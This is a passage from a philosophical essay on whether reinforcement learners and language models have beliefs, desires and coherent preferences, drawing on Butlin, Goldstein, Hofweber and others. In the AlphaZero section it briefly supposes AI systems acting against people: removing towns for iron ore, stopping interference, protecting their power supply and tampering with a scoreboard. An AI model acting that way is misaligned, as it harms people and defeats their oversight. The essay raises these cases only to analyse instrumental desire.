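A stored value also has the wrong direction of fit for a desire, because Q-learning corrects it whenever the reward falls short. It looks more like a belief about how much reward an action will bring. But no separate desire for reward combines with it to produce the action, so a philosopher who accepts that a single state can be both a belief and a desire might call it a "besire".

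Ward uses "trigger" for a state that reliably brings about one particular behaviour, such as the firing of a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract. On her view, triggers don't represent anything to be done. The stored value for pressing the lever is a trigger, because it promotes only lever-pressing. DQN's value function as a whole is a better candidate for representing something to be done, because it leads to high scores through many different combinations of moves. But Ward also requires that small changes in the state make corresponding changes in the outcome. Altering a few numbers in DQN would probably just make it play worse, whereas altering someone's desire for tea should make her pursue something else.

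The entry for food in the model-based program's reward table is a much better candidate for a desire. It can promote pressing a lever, pushing a button or crossing a room, depending on what the program has recorded about each, and it persists when the program fails to get any food. The program does revise the entry when food brings no reward, but this need not mean that the entry is only an estimate, a belief that food brings reward, and that reward is all the program wants. People's desires can change in much the same way. Someone who used to love oysters and now finds them disgusting stops wanting them, and we say that her desire has changed, not that she wanted only pleasure all along. Whatever its origin, the entry for food functions as a desire for food when the program chooses.

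### Why Butlin counts reinforcement learners as agents

Butlin argues that even a model-free learner is an agent in a minimal sense. He starts from Dretske's view that an action is behaviour that an internal state controls as a result of learning. Suppose a bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in front of it, and it learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, the pecking is then an action.

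But these conditions also fit AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Engineers trained it by showing it a picture, comparing its answer with the right one, and adjusting it to make the right answer more likely. It developed patterns of activity that go with pictures of pandas, and learned to answer "panda" when those patterns occur. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but Butlin thinks it would be odd to call AlexNet an agent.

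The difference, he argues, is in how they learn. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which every example comes with the correct answer, and the system's answer has no effect on which example comes next. Nobody gives a reinforcement learner the correct action, and what it does affects what it faces next. It can therefore learn to do something because of what this makes possible later, as the robot learned to press the button. Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

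- it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning; and
- this process is sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs, and works to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

This standard has some surprising consequences. A system is still an agent after engineers stop training it, because learning of the right kind explains what it does. But a second system trained by supervised learning to copy its behaviour perfectly is not an agent. Nor is a program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best, since its choices don't change the situation it faces. The model-free program with the lever and the chain is not an agent either, at least when getting the food takes only one step.

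An interpretationist will object to the verdict about the copy. If two systems behave identically, the same beliefs and desires will predict both equally well, and for Dennett that is all there is to having them. Butlin's answer depends on his view that having a goal means being subject to a standard of success. He thinks this standard comes from a history of learning or selection, as a heart's function does. That makes it plausible that such a history can give a system a goal, but it is less clear that only such a history can. Anyone who relied on the copy to finish a game would judge its moves by the same standard as the original's.

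Butlin says he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit. DQN can therefore be an agent in his sense and still do badly on the devaluation test. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency more strictly, as the ability to model the outcomes of different actions. By that definition, a system with only stored values is not an agent.

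### Searching ahead and acting for reasons

In a later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes the bolder claim that systems searching ahead with a model of their environment can do something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

Davidson's account of primary reasons gives this some support. Before the food lost its value, the model-based program had one entry linking the lever to food and another giving food a value of 10. The entries share the term "food", just as the cook's desire and belief shared "improving the taste of the stew". Together they cause the program to press the lever, and changing either can change what it does. The program can also be wrong about means. If someone secretly disconnects the lever, pressing it is a failed attempt to get food, and we can tell this from the program's records. Hurley had trouble finding anything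 in a thermostat that would support such a distinction.

Butterfill would ask for more, because he thinks an agent who acts for a reason is aware of something as favouring the action. Multiplying and comparing numbers doesn't guarantee that awareness. Davidson would instead object that a belief needs other beliefs around it. Our program's entry for "food" connects with one lever and one number, and we could relabel it "money" or "applause" without changing anything the program does. The program has the structure of a reason, but too little else to make the entry a belief about food.

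This objection weakens as the model becomes richer. A robot that could find food in many places, tell when it had spoiled, and carry some to another robot would give us better reason to say that its model was about food. So Butlin's claim seems more plausible for systems that search ahead in a detailed model than for the very simple programs that make the idea easy to explain.

### AlphaZero and unproductive desires

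DQN learns each Atari game separately and loses its ability to play one when it trains on another. Anything it could be said to want concerns the game it has learned. This raises the question of whether a system's goals can concern only one part of the world (a domain restriction).

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) think that such systems have real but "unproductive" desires. A productive desire can direct behaviour in many kinds of situation, usually by combining with beliefs to produce more specific desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that believes there is salad nearby comes to want the salad. Even a desire for as many paperclips as possible is highly productive, since a machine that had it and believed people would interfere might want to stop them. By contrast, AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess better than any human, has a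 desire that leads only to desires about the board, such as to move a pawn from d2 to d3.

They use this idea to argue that a specialized machine can't turn itself into a general one:

1. Beliefs alone don't move an agent to act. It also needs a desire that bears on the situation.
2. So an agent can act in many kinds of situation only if its desires are productive.
3. An agent can get new beliefs from the world, but it can get new desires only from desires it already has, unless something outside it intervenes, such as a programmer or natural selection.
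4. A desire that comes from another desire is never more productive than the one it came from.
5. So an agent with only unproductive desires will never acquire productive ones by itself, however much it learns.

They dispute Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously in a powerful AI system, though they accept that people could build a general agent deliberately. They describe a machine, "Iron Ore AI", that has a very productive desire to make iron but seems harmless at first because it knows little. As it learns more, it starts planning to remove the towns built over the ore. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, but don't argue for this at length.

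The weak point is the claim that a derived desire is never more productive than its source. The pawn move fits this claim because it is a small step in a larger plan. But the means to a narrow end can be very broad. Someone who wants only to win Saturday's chess tournament may come to want money for the train, a good night's sleep and a talk with a noisy neighbour about keeping quiet.

Jebari and Lundborg consider a similar objection about a robot lawnmower that learns that sticks get in its way and so comes to want to remove a tree. They reply that we imagine such machines have wider aims than they do. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, is only trying to change direction when it bumps into something, not to clean the room. This is probably right about the vacuum cleaner, but they accept the dispositional view of desire. On that view, if AlphaZero believed that a power cut would stop it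 from reaching a winning position, and could do something about it, it would be disposed to protect the power supply.

What a desire can lead to depends partly on the agent's beliefs, and Jebari and Lundborg agree that an agent can acquire new beliefs by learning. AlphaZero will never learn about power cuts because it receives only chess positions and produces only moves. Their conclusion is therefore correct about AlphaZero, but it does not extend to a machine with the same goal that could observe and affect much more of the world.

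### Do desires come only from other desires?

Jebari and Lundborg support their claim about new desires with direction of fit. Looking out of the window can show me that I am right to believe it is raining, but not that I am right to want rain. They conclude that only my existing desires can reinforce a new one.

The experiments with rats make this less obvious. Drinking sugar water for the first time may make a thirsty rat want it much more and work harder for it, even though the rat has not worked out that sugar water would serve some other end. Similarly, a person can come to love opera after a friend drags her to one, without having wanted anything that opera turned out to provide.

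They could answer that the rat already wanted to relieve its thirst, and that this desire reinforced the new one. For opera they would have to find something similar, perhaps a general desire for pleasure. But then they would be counting any tendency to find things rewarding as a desire, and the premise would mean only that experience can't create wants in a creature that finds nothing rewarding. That is true, but it doesn't limit what other creatures may come to want. Philosophers who think beliefs about value can motivate us by themselves, including some critics of the orthogonality thesis, would reject the premise for a different reason.

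Since 2020, developers have trained systems far more broadly than AlphaZero. Language models such as GPT-3 and PaLM learned to predict the next word in huge quantities of text on almost every subject. Butlin argues that this training doesn't make them agents, because their predictions during training don't affect what they see next. But he notes that developers can train them further by reinforcement, as they did with InstructGPT, which learned to give responses that people rated highly.

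These systems are not counterexamples to the argument, because no narrow game-player widened its own goals to produce them. People supplied the text and the ratings, which is the kind of outside influence that Jebari and Lundborg allow for. The systems do make the argument less reassuring, because a barrier to machines broadening themselves offers little protection if developers broaden them on purpose, which they have had strong commercial reasons to do.

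Broad abilities also don't show that a system has a productive desire. A model that can write a poem, fix a program and plan a holiday might have one wide goal, such as giving answers that people like, or many separate tendencies that were trained together. AlphaZero's outputs are narrow because its moves affect only the game, but a system that produces only words can order a meal or persuade someone to open a door. We can therefore infer less about the range of such a system's goals from the range of its outputs.

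### Winning or arranging pieces

Jebari and Lundborg say that AlphaZero wants to arrange the pieces into a winning position, not to win chess matches. They argue that if it wanted to win matches and had adequate beliefs, it would try to persuade people to play. But AlphaZero doesn't have those beliefs, so its failure to look for opponents could be due to either a narrow desire or complete ignorance of opponents, just as different combinations of belief and desire could explain Lena's choice of the cinema.

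A third possibility is that AlphaZero wants a high score. They say that a computer that learns to save sheep in a game is trying to maximize its score. If AlphaZero wants the same, its desire may not be narrow, because a machine that wanted a high score might, with the right beliefs, tamper with the scoreboard.

Ward holds that a directive representation must be able to bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A state that steers AlphaZero towards checkmate seems to meet this condition, since it can do so with a knight in one position and a rook in another. One could object that these are the same behaviour, making a move. How to count behaviours is a general problem for Ward, since a heart could be said to behave differently at 80 and 90 beats a minute. One of her suggestions is to count them in whatever way helps to explain what the system does. We could hardly explain a game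 of chess without distinguishing between moves, so on this approach the state meets her condition.

However, Ward's condition is about when a state represents anything, which she separates from the question of what gives the state its content. We can still borrow her idea of varying the circumstances. She imagines an animal with a state that always gets it back to its birthplace, by swimming when it is in water and flying when it is in the air. We say that the state is for getting home because the destination stays the same while the movements change. To find out what AlphaZero's state is for, we would look for circumstances in which the system could win without arranging the pieces, or the reverse.

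Suppose the rules of chess changed so that a player who is checkmated wins. A system that wanted a particular arrangement of pieces would keep giving checkmate, while a system that wanted to win would try to get its own king checkmated once it knew the new rule. AlphaZero would probably do some of both. It uses the rules its programmers supplied to recognize the end of a game when it searches ahead, so near the end it would find the new way to win. But it learned to judge positions by playing under the old rules, so earlier in the game it would still head for positions that used to be good. Further training would remove the conflict, and we could describe that training either as teaching it how to win or as giving it something new to want.

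At most, this test can show whether AlphaZero's goal is a certain arrangement of pieces or a win under the rules. It can't show whether AlphaZero wants to win matches in a sense that would lead it to seek out opponents, because nothing AlphaZero can do would bring about a match. We could connect it to an email account and teach it about people, but then we would be studying a different system. The more cautious interpretation is that AlphaZero's goal extends no further than the board. This interpretation gives a system's desires only as much content as we need to explain what the system can do. Similarly, we would not say that an owl hunting a vole wants to maintain the balance of nature.

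### Coherence between an agent and its surroundings

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing reward is not enough for intelligent behaviour, and propose "coherence" as a second principle. They use the term to mean a good fit between an agent and its surroundings, which differs from a fit among the agent's own attitudes. Omar would have the first kind of fit but not the second if, for example, he kept a perfectly organized desk but booked a concert and a flight for the same evening.

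Their argument begins with an assumption behind standard reinforcement learning, that the present state is "Markov", meaning it contains everything relevant to what will happen next. A chess position nearly meets this condition, but a glance at an oven doesn't tell you how long the cake has been in it. When the assumption fails, an agent can try to remember what it needs, or it can change its surroundings. For example, expert Tetris players rotate the falling pieces on the screen rather than in their heads. In a well-known philosophical example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes a museum's address in a notebook he always carries.

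Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that such actions can lead to more reward, but deny that reward drives the actions. They point out that the benefit of a tidy workspace may come so late that a reward-driven system would struggle to learn to tidy up. This is a good reason to give a system another way of learning, but it does not show that tidying up needs an aim of its own. Our robot learned to press a button because pressing it led to a charger, even though the press itself earned no reward. A system with a better memory might learn the value of a notebook in the same way.

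They also suggest how to represent coherence mathematically. A common way to calculate the value of an action is to multiply features of the situation, φ, by weights, *w*, that the agent has learned. They propose making both of these complex numbers, which have an angle as well as a size. If the angles differ by θ, the result is

|*w*||φ|(cos θ + *i* sin θ)

Suppose the sizes are 2 and 3. If the angles match, the value is 6. If they are 60 degrees apart, it is about 3 + 5.2*i*, and if they are 90 degrees apart, it is 6*i*, which has no real part. The agent tries to increase the real part. The imaginary part stands for "epistemic torque", roughly how confused the agent is by its situation. Organizing a workspace could bring the angles closer together and so increase the real part, even though no reward has arrived.

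The agent can bring the angles together in two ways, by changing its weights or by changing the features through which it sees the world. At 60 degrees apart, it could double the real value from 3 to 6 just by seeing its situation differently. Sometimes that would be an insight, but it could also be self-deception, as when Felix improved the fit among his attitudes by deciding that his friends didn't mind about the third plate. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' proposal, the raw observations stay fixed, which might limit such self-deception, but the agent learns its own features from them. The proposal includes no algorithm or experiment, so we don't yet know what would make a system prefer an accurate view of its surroundings to a comfortable one.

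## Whether language models have beliefs and desires that fit together

AlphaZero can act only by making moves in a board game, so we cannot learn from its behaviour whether it could want anything beyond the board. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can by contrast produce a sensible sentence expressing almost any belief or desire, but it is hard to tell whether they have any of them.

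### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. After "The cat sat on the", it should give "mat" a higher probability than "aardvark". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how the model calculates these probabilities. The model turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Each layer updates a token's numbers using those for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "sat" might come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. The model calculates the probabilities from the final numbers for the last token. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

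The program can always pick the most likely token, which engineers call greedy selection, or it can draw one at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often.

Developers train these models in two phases. In pre-training, they give the model the beginnings of existing texts and adjust it to make the actual continuations more likely. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate its responses, and developers adjust it to make highly rated responses more likely. A chatbot gives the fine-tuned model the whole conversation again each time the user sends a message.

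A language agent adds memory and goals to a language model. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a description in English of its job, relationships and goals. A program records what the agent observes in a file called a memory stream, and has a language model (GPT-3.5) rate each memory's importance. The model then draws general conclusions from the relevant memories and writes a plan for the day. The program stores the plan in the same file, uses it to guide what the agent does, and can revise it when something unexpected happens. Other language agents also have tools, such as web browsers and code editors.

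### Keeping track of a board

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and then whether they have stable dispositions to act. They take five conditions on representations from existing theories. A representation should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognizable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection. They find strong evidence that language models meet all five conditions.

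One of their main examples is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists did not describe the rules or the board, but the model learned to produce mostly legal moves. Li's group then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. The model did equally well on games with an opening that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not simply memorized games.

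This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the board, but no evidence that it wants to win. It learned to continue lists of moves, and a system that tracked the board and wanted nothing could do that just as well. The model also uses its record of the board for only one activity, which makes the record like the stored rule of grammar that Stich declined to call a belief. A model trained on text about many subjects can use stored information in many more ways, so its internal states are better candidates for beliefs.

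Goldstein and Levinstein think realists about representation will find the question easier to settle than interpretationists will, because researchers can inspect every number inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), however, argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the methods for matching internal states with beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile, and that interpretation should start from behaviour. A probe can find information that makes no difference to what a model does, so even a realist has to look at how internal states affect action.

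### Playing games and writing code

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that some language models can act, despite the objection that they only produce text, because they control robots. For example, Google's PaLM-E can direct a robotic arm to pick up a bag of potato chips. They add that someone who could only write messages might still have plenty of beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence about action includes experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. A later version didn't change its offers, but tended to ask for less as responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign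 that models can use game theory to deal with other players.

Lena's choice of the cinema shows why this evidence is weak. A generous offer might come from a desire to be fair, or from a desire for money together with a belief that the other player will refuse a low offer. Or the earlier rounds, which are part of the text the model is continuing, may make larger numbers more probable. We could learn more by changing the rules so that the other player can't refuse. An offer made to avoid refusal should then shrink.

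Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the tests to pass and believes a particular function contains an error, much as we said the man who fetched a ladder wanted the radio on.

Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user sets the agent's goal, the agent usually begins each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour results from influences with no clear order of priority, including pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's requests.

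The source of the goal seems the least serious of these. An employee who wants to finish a report because her manager asked for it still wants to finish it. An agent that lacks memory between sessions can still have beliefs during one, and the Smallville agents do keep their memories. But the mixture of influences bears directly on coherence. Suppose a developer tells an agent to keep costs down and a user tells it to try every option. If the agent favours the developer on Monday and the user on Tuesday, it may undo its own work.

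Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They conclude that the evidence does not settle whether models have stable dispositions to act.

### Beliefs and goals in a file

One Smallville agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

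This looks much like acting on a belief and a desire. The agent's file contained a sentence about the party it wanted and other sentences about the people it had met, and we could change these separately. If we edited the file to say that a neighbour had left town, the agent would presumably stop trying to invite him but carry on planning the party. If we deleted the goal, the same facts about the neighbours would no longer give it a reason to invite anyone. We could not make such separate changes to the model-free program with the lever.

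Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check language agents against a range of theories, including Jerry Fodor's. Fodor was a realist who required beliefs and desires to have content, have causal powers, and largely follow our everyday generalizations about them.

| Theory | What it requires | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to act and think | Being disposed to do what would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
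| Interpretationism | Behaviour best made sense of by attributing beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Fodor's realism | States with content and causal powers that largely follow everyday generalizations | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | Dispositions to act, think and have conscious experiences | Borderline, if they are not conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | Being disposed to feel pleasure when what one wants seems to be the case | No desires, if they are not conscious |
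| Psychofunctionalism | States that work as beliefs and desires do in human psychology | Perhaps not |

The "yes" for Fodor's theory is less secure than it looks in the table. A sentence in a file has no effect until something reads it. When the man with Alzheimer's disease writes a museum's address in his notebook, the entry could count as a belief only because he can read it and act on it. In the same way, the sentences in the Smallville files have effects only through a language model. If the model responds to the same sentence very differently on different occasions, the sentence does not have the steady effect that Fodor requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's verdict therefore relies partly on the model's responses being stable, which Goldstein, writing with Levinstein, calls an open question.

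Language agents meet two other demands rather well. The same model reads every sentence in the file, so it can in principle combine any recorded belief with any goal. A programmer can also write in a goal for anything English can describe, even Anscombe's example of a saucer of mud, although she would ask whether the agent saw anything good about having one.

However, the file has no rule against incompatible intentions like the one in Rao and Georgeff's logic. The memory stream could keep both an agent's plan to hear a band and its plan to fly to its sister on the same evening. The language model might detect the conflict if it received both entries together, but not if the program left one out as irrelevant.

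### Arguing from what a chatbot does

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever don't begin with theories of belief and desire. They defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes as the claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
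2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a subject knows something about it, and therefore has beliefs about it.
3. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever don't think ChatGPT's mistakes count against its having a mind. Children say bizarre things and adults remember events that never happened, but we don't conclude that they have no minds.

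In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) think it too simple to infer knowledge from correct answers. We can learn facts from a dictionary, but it is doubtful that the dictionary knows them. Tracks in the snow can tell us which animals have passed, though the snow knows nothing about animals. Cappelen and Dever could reply that ChatGPT, unlike a dictionary, responds to questions and revises its answers when someone corrects it.

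That difference is real, but the third step needs more support. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons. Someone asks a question because she wants to know something and believes that her hearer may know it. If "answering" means replying for reasons like these, we can't simply observe that ChatGPT answers questions, because whether it has such reasons is what we are trying to find out. We can observe ChatGPT answering if the word only means producing a correct reply, but it doesn't follow that ChatGPT has goals.

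Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction. They hold that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, think it implausible that models have them, and conclude that the outputs are meaningless. Like Cappelen and Dever, they connect using language with having intentions. But Cappelen and Dever are surer that ChatGPT uses language, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye are surer that it has no suitable intentions, so the connection alone doesn't settle who is right.

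Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, the beliefs and desires we attribute to ChatGPT based on one answer may not fit those we attribute to it based on the next.

### Why the likeliest text may not be the best choice

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a system which predicts words is bound to be incoherent. An agent compares actions by how well they would satisfy its desires, given its beliefs. A language model compares pieces of text by how likely they are to come next. Goldstein thinks the structures of these two methods are too different for one to reliably substitute for the other.

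Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities are themselves sensible, so that answers to related questions get related probabilities. For example, "yes" should be as likely after "Is A true?" as "no" is after "Is A not true?". Real models don't always meet this assumption. Some early ones that had learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space could not answer "Who was the first woman in space?". But he argues that even a model without such gaps would give incoherent outputs.

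Suppose a model has learned from travel writing how people rank three kinds of holiday.

| Share of writers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 5 | beach | city | mountains |
| 1 in 5 | city | mountains | beach |
| 1 in 5 | mountains | beach | city |
| 1 in 5 | mountains | city | beach |

We ask the model to choose between two holidays at a time, with each choice in a new conversation. The probabilities it gives the two holidays match the shares of writers who favor each one. The program uses greedy selection, which always picks the most probable option.

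- Beach or city? Three writers in five prefer the beach, so "beach" has a probability of 0.6 and the model chooses it.
- City or mountains? "City" has a probability of 0.6.
- Mountains or beach? "Mountains" has a probability of 0.6.

The choices go in a circle, like those of Davidson's tenant, and a dealer could exploit the model in the same way. (Goldstein uses these proportions with three unnamed actions.) Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox. A group's majority preferences can go in a circle even when every voter's own ranking is consistent, and the model's choices in effect follow the majority preferences of the writers it learned from.

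An agent unsure which of these rankings to adopt could average them instead. If it gives each writer's first choice a value of 10, the second 6 and the third 0, the city scores (2 × 6 + 10 + 0 + 6) ÷ 5 = 5.6, while the beach and the mountains each score 5.2. The agent should then choose the city over either of the others. Preferences based on scores like these can never form a circle.

Predictions can fail in the same way. Imagine a race that Red might win, or Blue, or someone else. A model spreads its probability over three views of the odds:

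| Probability of this view | Red wins | Blue wins | Red or Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

In each row, the probabilities for Red and Blue add up to the probability for either. But if we ask the three questions separately, the most likely answers are 30% for Red, 40% for Blue and 30% for either. The last answer is 30% because the last two rows both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. In Goldstein's imaginary casino, such a model would pay $30 for a $100 bet on Red and $40 for one on Blue, then sell a $100 bet on either for $30. It would lose $40 whoever won. A person who averaged the three rows, weighting each by its probability, would answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up.

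Some philosophers think it is acceptable for people to answer each question with their best guess, even if the guesses don't fit together. Goldstein thinks this is much harder to accept when the outputs are actions.

### Can training or memory remove the circle?

Fine-tuning may matter to Goldstein's argument, although he says it makes no difference because a fine-tuned model still selects its outputs by their probabilities. The model's preferences form a circle because it spreads its probability over several rankings. Goldstein expects this spread because pre-training rewards a model for matching varied text and the training method penalizes extreme predictions. Developers who reward consistent choices are training the model to do something other than match varied text.

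Suppose training raises the probability of choosing the beach over the city, the city over the mountains, and the beach over the mountains to 0.99 each. Greedy selection then gives no circle. If the program draws its answers at random, the chance that three separate answers form a circle falls from 28% to about 1%. After such training, the probabilities reflect which outputs earned reward rather than what a writer would be likely to say, so the likeliest output may also be the one that the training treated as most valuable.

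Goldstein imagines an organism that does what best serves its desires 95% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. He allows that it could have beliefs and desires. A well-trained model might resemble this organism, so his argument is stronger against models that are only pre-trained. But training a model to be consistent about holidays doesn't guarantee that it will be consistent about jobs or medicines, and developers can't train it on every possible choice.

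He accepts that memory can help. If the text already shows the model choosing the beach over the city and the city over the mountains, the most likely continuation may be that it chooses the beach over the mountains. A language agent could keep a record of such choices for months. However, its ranking would depend on the order of the questions. If we first asked about the mountains and the beach and it chose the mountains, and it then chose the beach over the city, it would have to rank the mountains first to be consistent. Another order could put the city first. If a person's favourite holiday depended on the order of our questions, we would doubt that they had a favourite before we asked. The record can make an agent coherent from then on, but it does not show that the agent was expressing a desire it already had.

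A programmer could also have the model estimate values and probabilities, and use a calculator to multiply them. The agent would then choose the action with the highest expected value according to those estimates, though the model might give different estimates next time.

People are exploitable too, as Davidson's tenant and the participants in the Linda experiment show. Goldstein agrees that beliefs and desires don't require perfect coherence, but he thinks human lapses have a different explanation from a language model's. When a person's choices go in a circle, we can say that she generally pursues what she wants and that some bias or random disturbance has interfered. A model whose choices go in a circle is following its token probabilities as usual, and Goldstein thinks those probabilities explain its behaviour better than beliefs and desires would.

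But explaining a language model's output by its token probabilities predicts nothing until we know what those probabilities are, rather like saying that a person does whatever her nerves make her do. To predict whether a coding agent will run its tests again, we would usually do better to ask what it is trying to achieve. An interpretationist can say that someone who predicts the model only from its token probabilities misses a real pattern, as Dennett's Martians do when they predict human behavior from physics alone.

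Goldstein's argument is a greater challenge to realists. He holds that a belief must combine with a desire to produce an estimate of how attractive an action is. Token probabilities can't be such estimates, because the probabilities of alternatives add up, unlike estimates of attractiveness. If "beach" has a probability of 0.4 and "city" 0.3, then one or the other has a probability of 0.7. But if a beach holiday is worth 10 and a city holiday 4, a holiday that might be either is worth something between 4 and 10, not 14. Goldstein grants that a model could contain other states that work like beliefs and desires and control its token probabilities, but he argues that its outputs would still be incoherent. Whether they would be again depends on how much training can reduce the spread.

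### Do the rules of coherence apply to a language model?

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a model's contradictions are failures, as we have assumed so far. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a rule that applies to her, whereas a toaster is "arational", meaning that no such rule applies to it. We might find a model's answers inconsistent and still wonder whether the rule applies to the model.

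Hofweber and colleagues grant that language models have representations, but argue that these are beliefs only if they are supposed to be true. A false belief is defective, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. In a model that is only pre-trained, representations are supposed to help predict text, so a false but simple picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text well. On their view, such a model therefore has no beliefs. There is also no reason for it to be consistent, because the text it is supposed to match is full of contradictions.

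If developers fine-tune a model by rewarding truthful responses, its internal states acquire the further function of being true, and can then be beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera or training it on text that developers selected for its truth might have the same effect. Since contradictory beliefs can't all be true, the rule against contradiction then applies to the model.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. We ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and compare the total probability of replies that agree, *A*, with the total probability of replies that disagree, *D*:

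credence in *p* = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

Suppose a model is asked whether *p* is true, and it gives a probability of 0.45 to "yes", 0.15 to other ways of agreeing, 0.2 to ways of disagreeing, and 0.2 to evasive replies. Leaving out the evasive replies, its credence in *p* is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. If the same method gives a credence of 0.45 that *p* is false, the two credences add up to 1.2, but in a model that aims at truth they should add up to 1.

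Accuracy is another reason for this rule, and it doesn't depend on betting. Ravi was 60% sure that it would rain and 60% sure that it would not. To measure his inaccuracy, we count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, square the distance between each credence and that value, and add the squares. Whatever the weather, his inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If he had been 50% sure of each, it would have been lower, at 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. James Joyce proved that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate however things turn out.

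When a fine-tuned model contradicts itself, it is still hard to tell whether it has failed. Pre-training favours matching text that contains contradictions, while fine-tuning favours truth. The contradiction might be a failure to follow the rule of coherence or a success at the pre-training task. To separate the two, researchers would have to control how contradictory the training text is.

Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe is true, which may be false. Raters also reward replies for being helpful, concise or elegant, so an internal state might persist because people liked its effects. Goldstein objects that these credences don't combine with desires to produce actions, as beliefs should. Hofweber and colleagues first establish that a state is a belief and then apply the rule, but Davidson would reverse that order, because for him a state is a belief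 only if it already fits well enough with the others.

They leave desires and intentions for later work. One could extend their account to plans. If developers reward an agent for completing tasks, incompatible plans work against the purpose of the training, so a rule against making them would apply. Extending the account to desires is harder because desires, unlike beliefs, are not supposed to match one consistent world.

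### Whose beliefs and desires?

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a language model plays different characters in different contexts and has no single fixed psychology of its own. A chatbot can write as a cheerful tutor in one conversation and a gloomy detective in the next. If they are right, a conflict between the tutor's answers and the detective's may not make the model incoherent, just as an actor is not incoherent for playing characters who want different things.

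Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session may produce a separate agent with its own desires. The one that plays chess with you wants to win and has no interest in writing poetry. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly describes what we talk to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, where "quasi" leaves open whether they are the real thing. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers considers for what we talk to: the model, the machines that run it, a virtual copy of the model, and the thread of a conversation. Chalmers chooses the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with an online shopping cart, which a customer treats as a single cart even though it runs on many machines around the world.

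*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a related view, on which the beliefs and desires belong to a character that exists in the conversation. More than one language model can sustain the same character, with the user's help.

These views make the demand for coherence much easier to meet, perhaps too easy. Desires have few chances to conflict in a short conversation. We saw Clara's problem only by following her for several months. If we had counted her as a new person each month, we would have found no problem, but we would also have missed that one person was losing money the whole time. A conversation that lasts for weeks, or an agent that keeps its memories, gives us more to examine.

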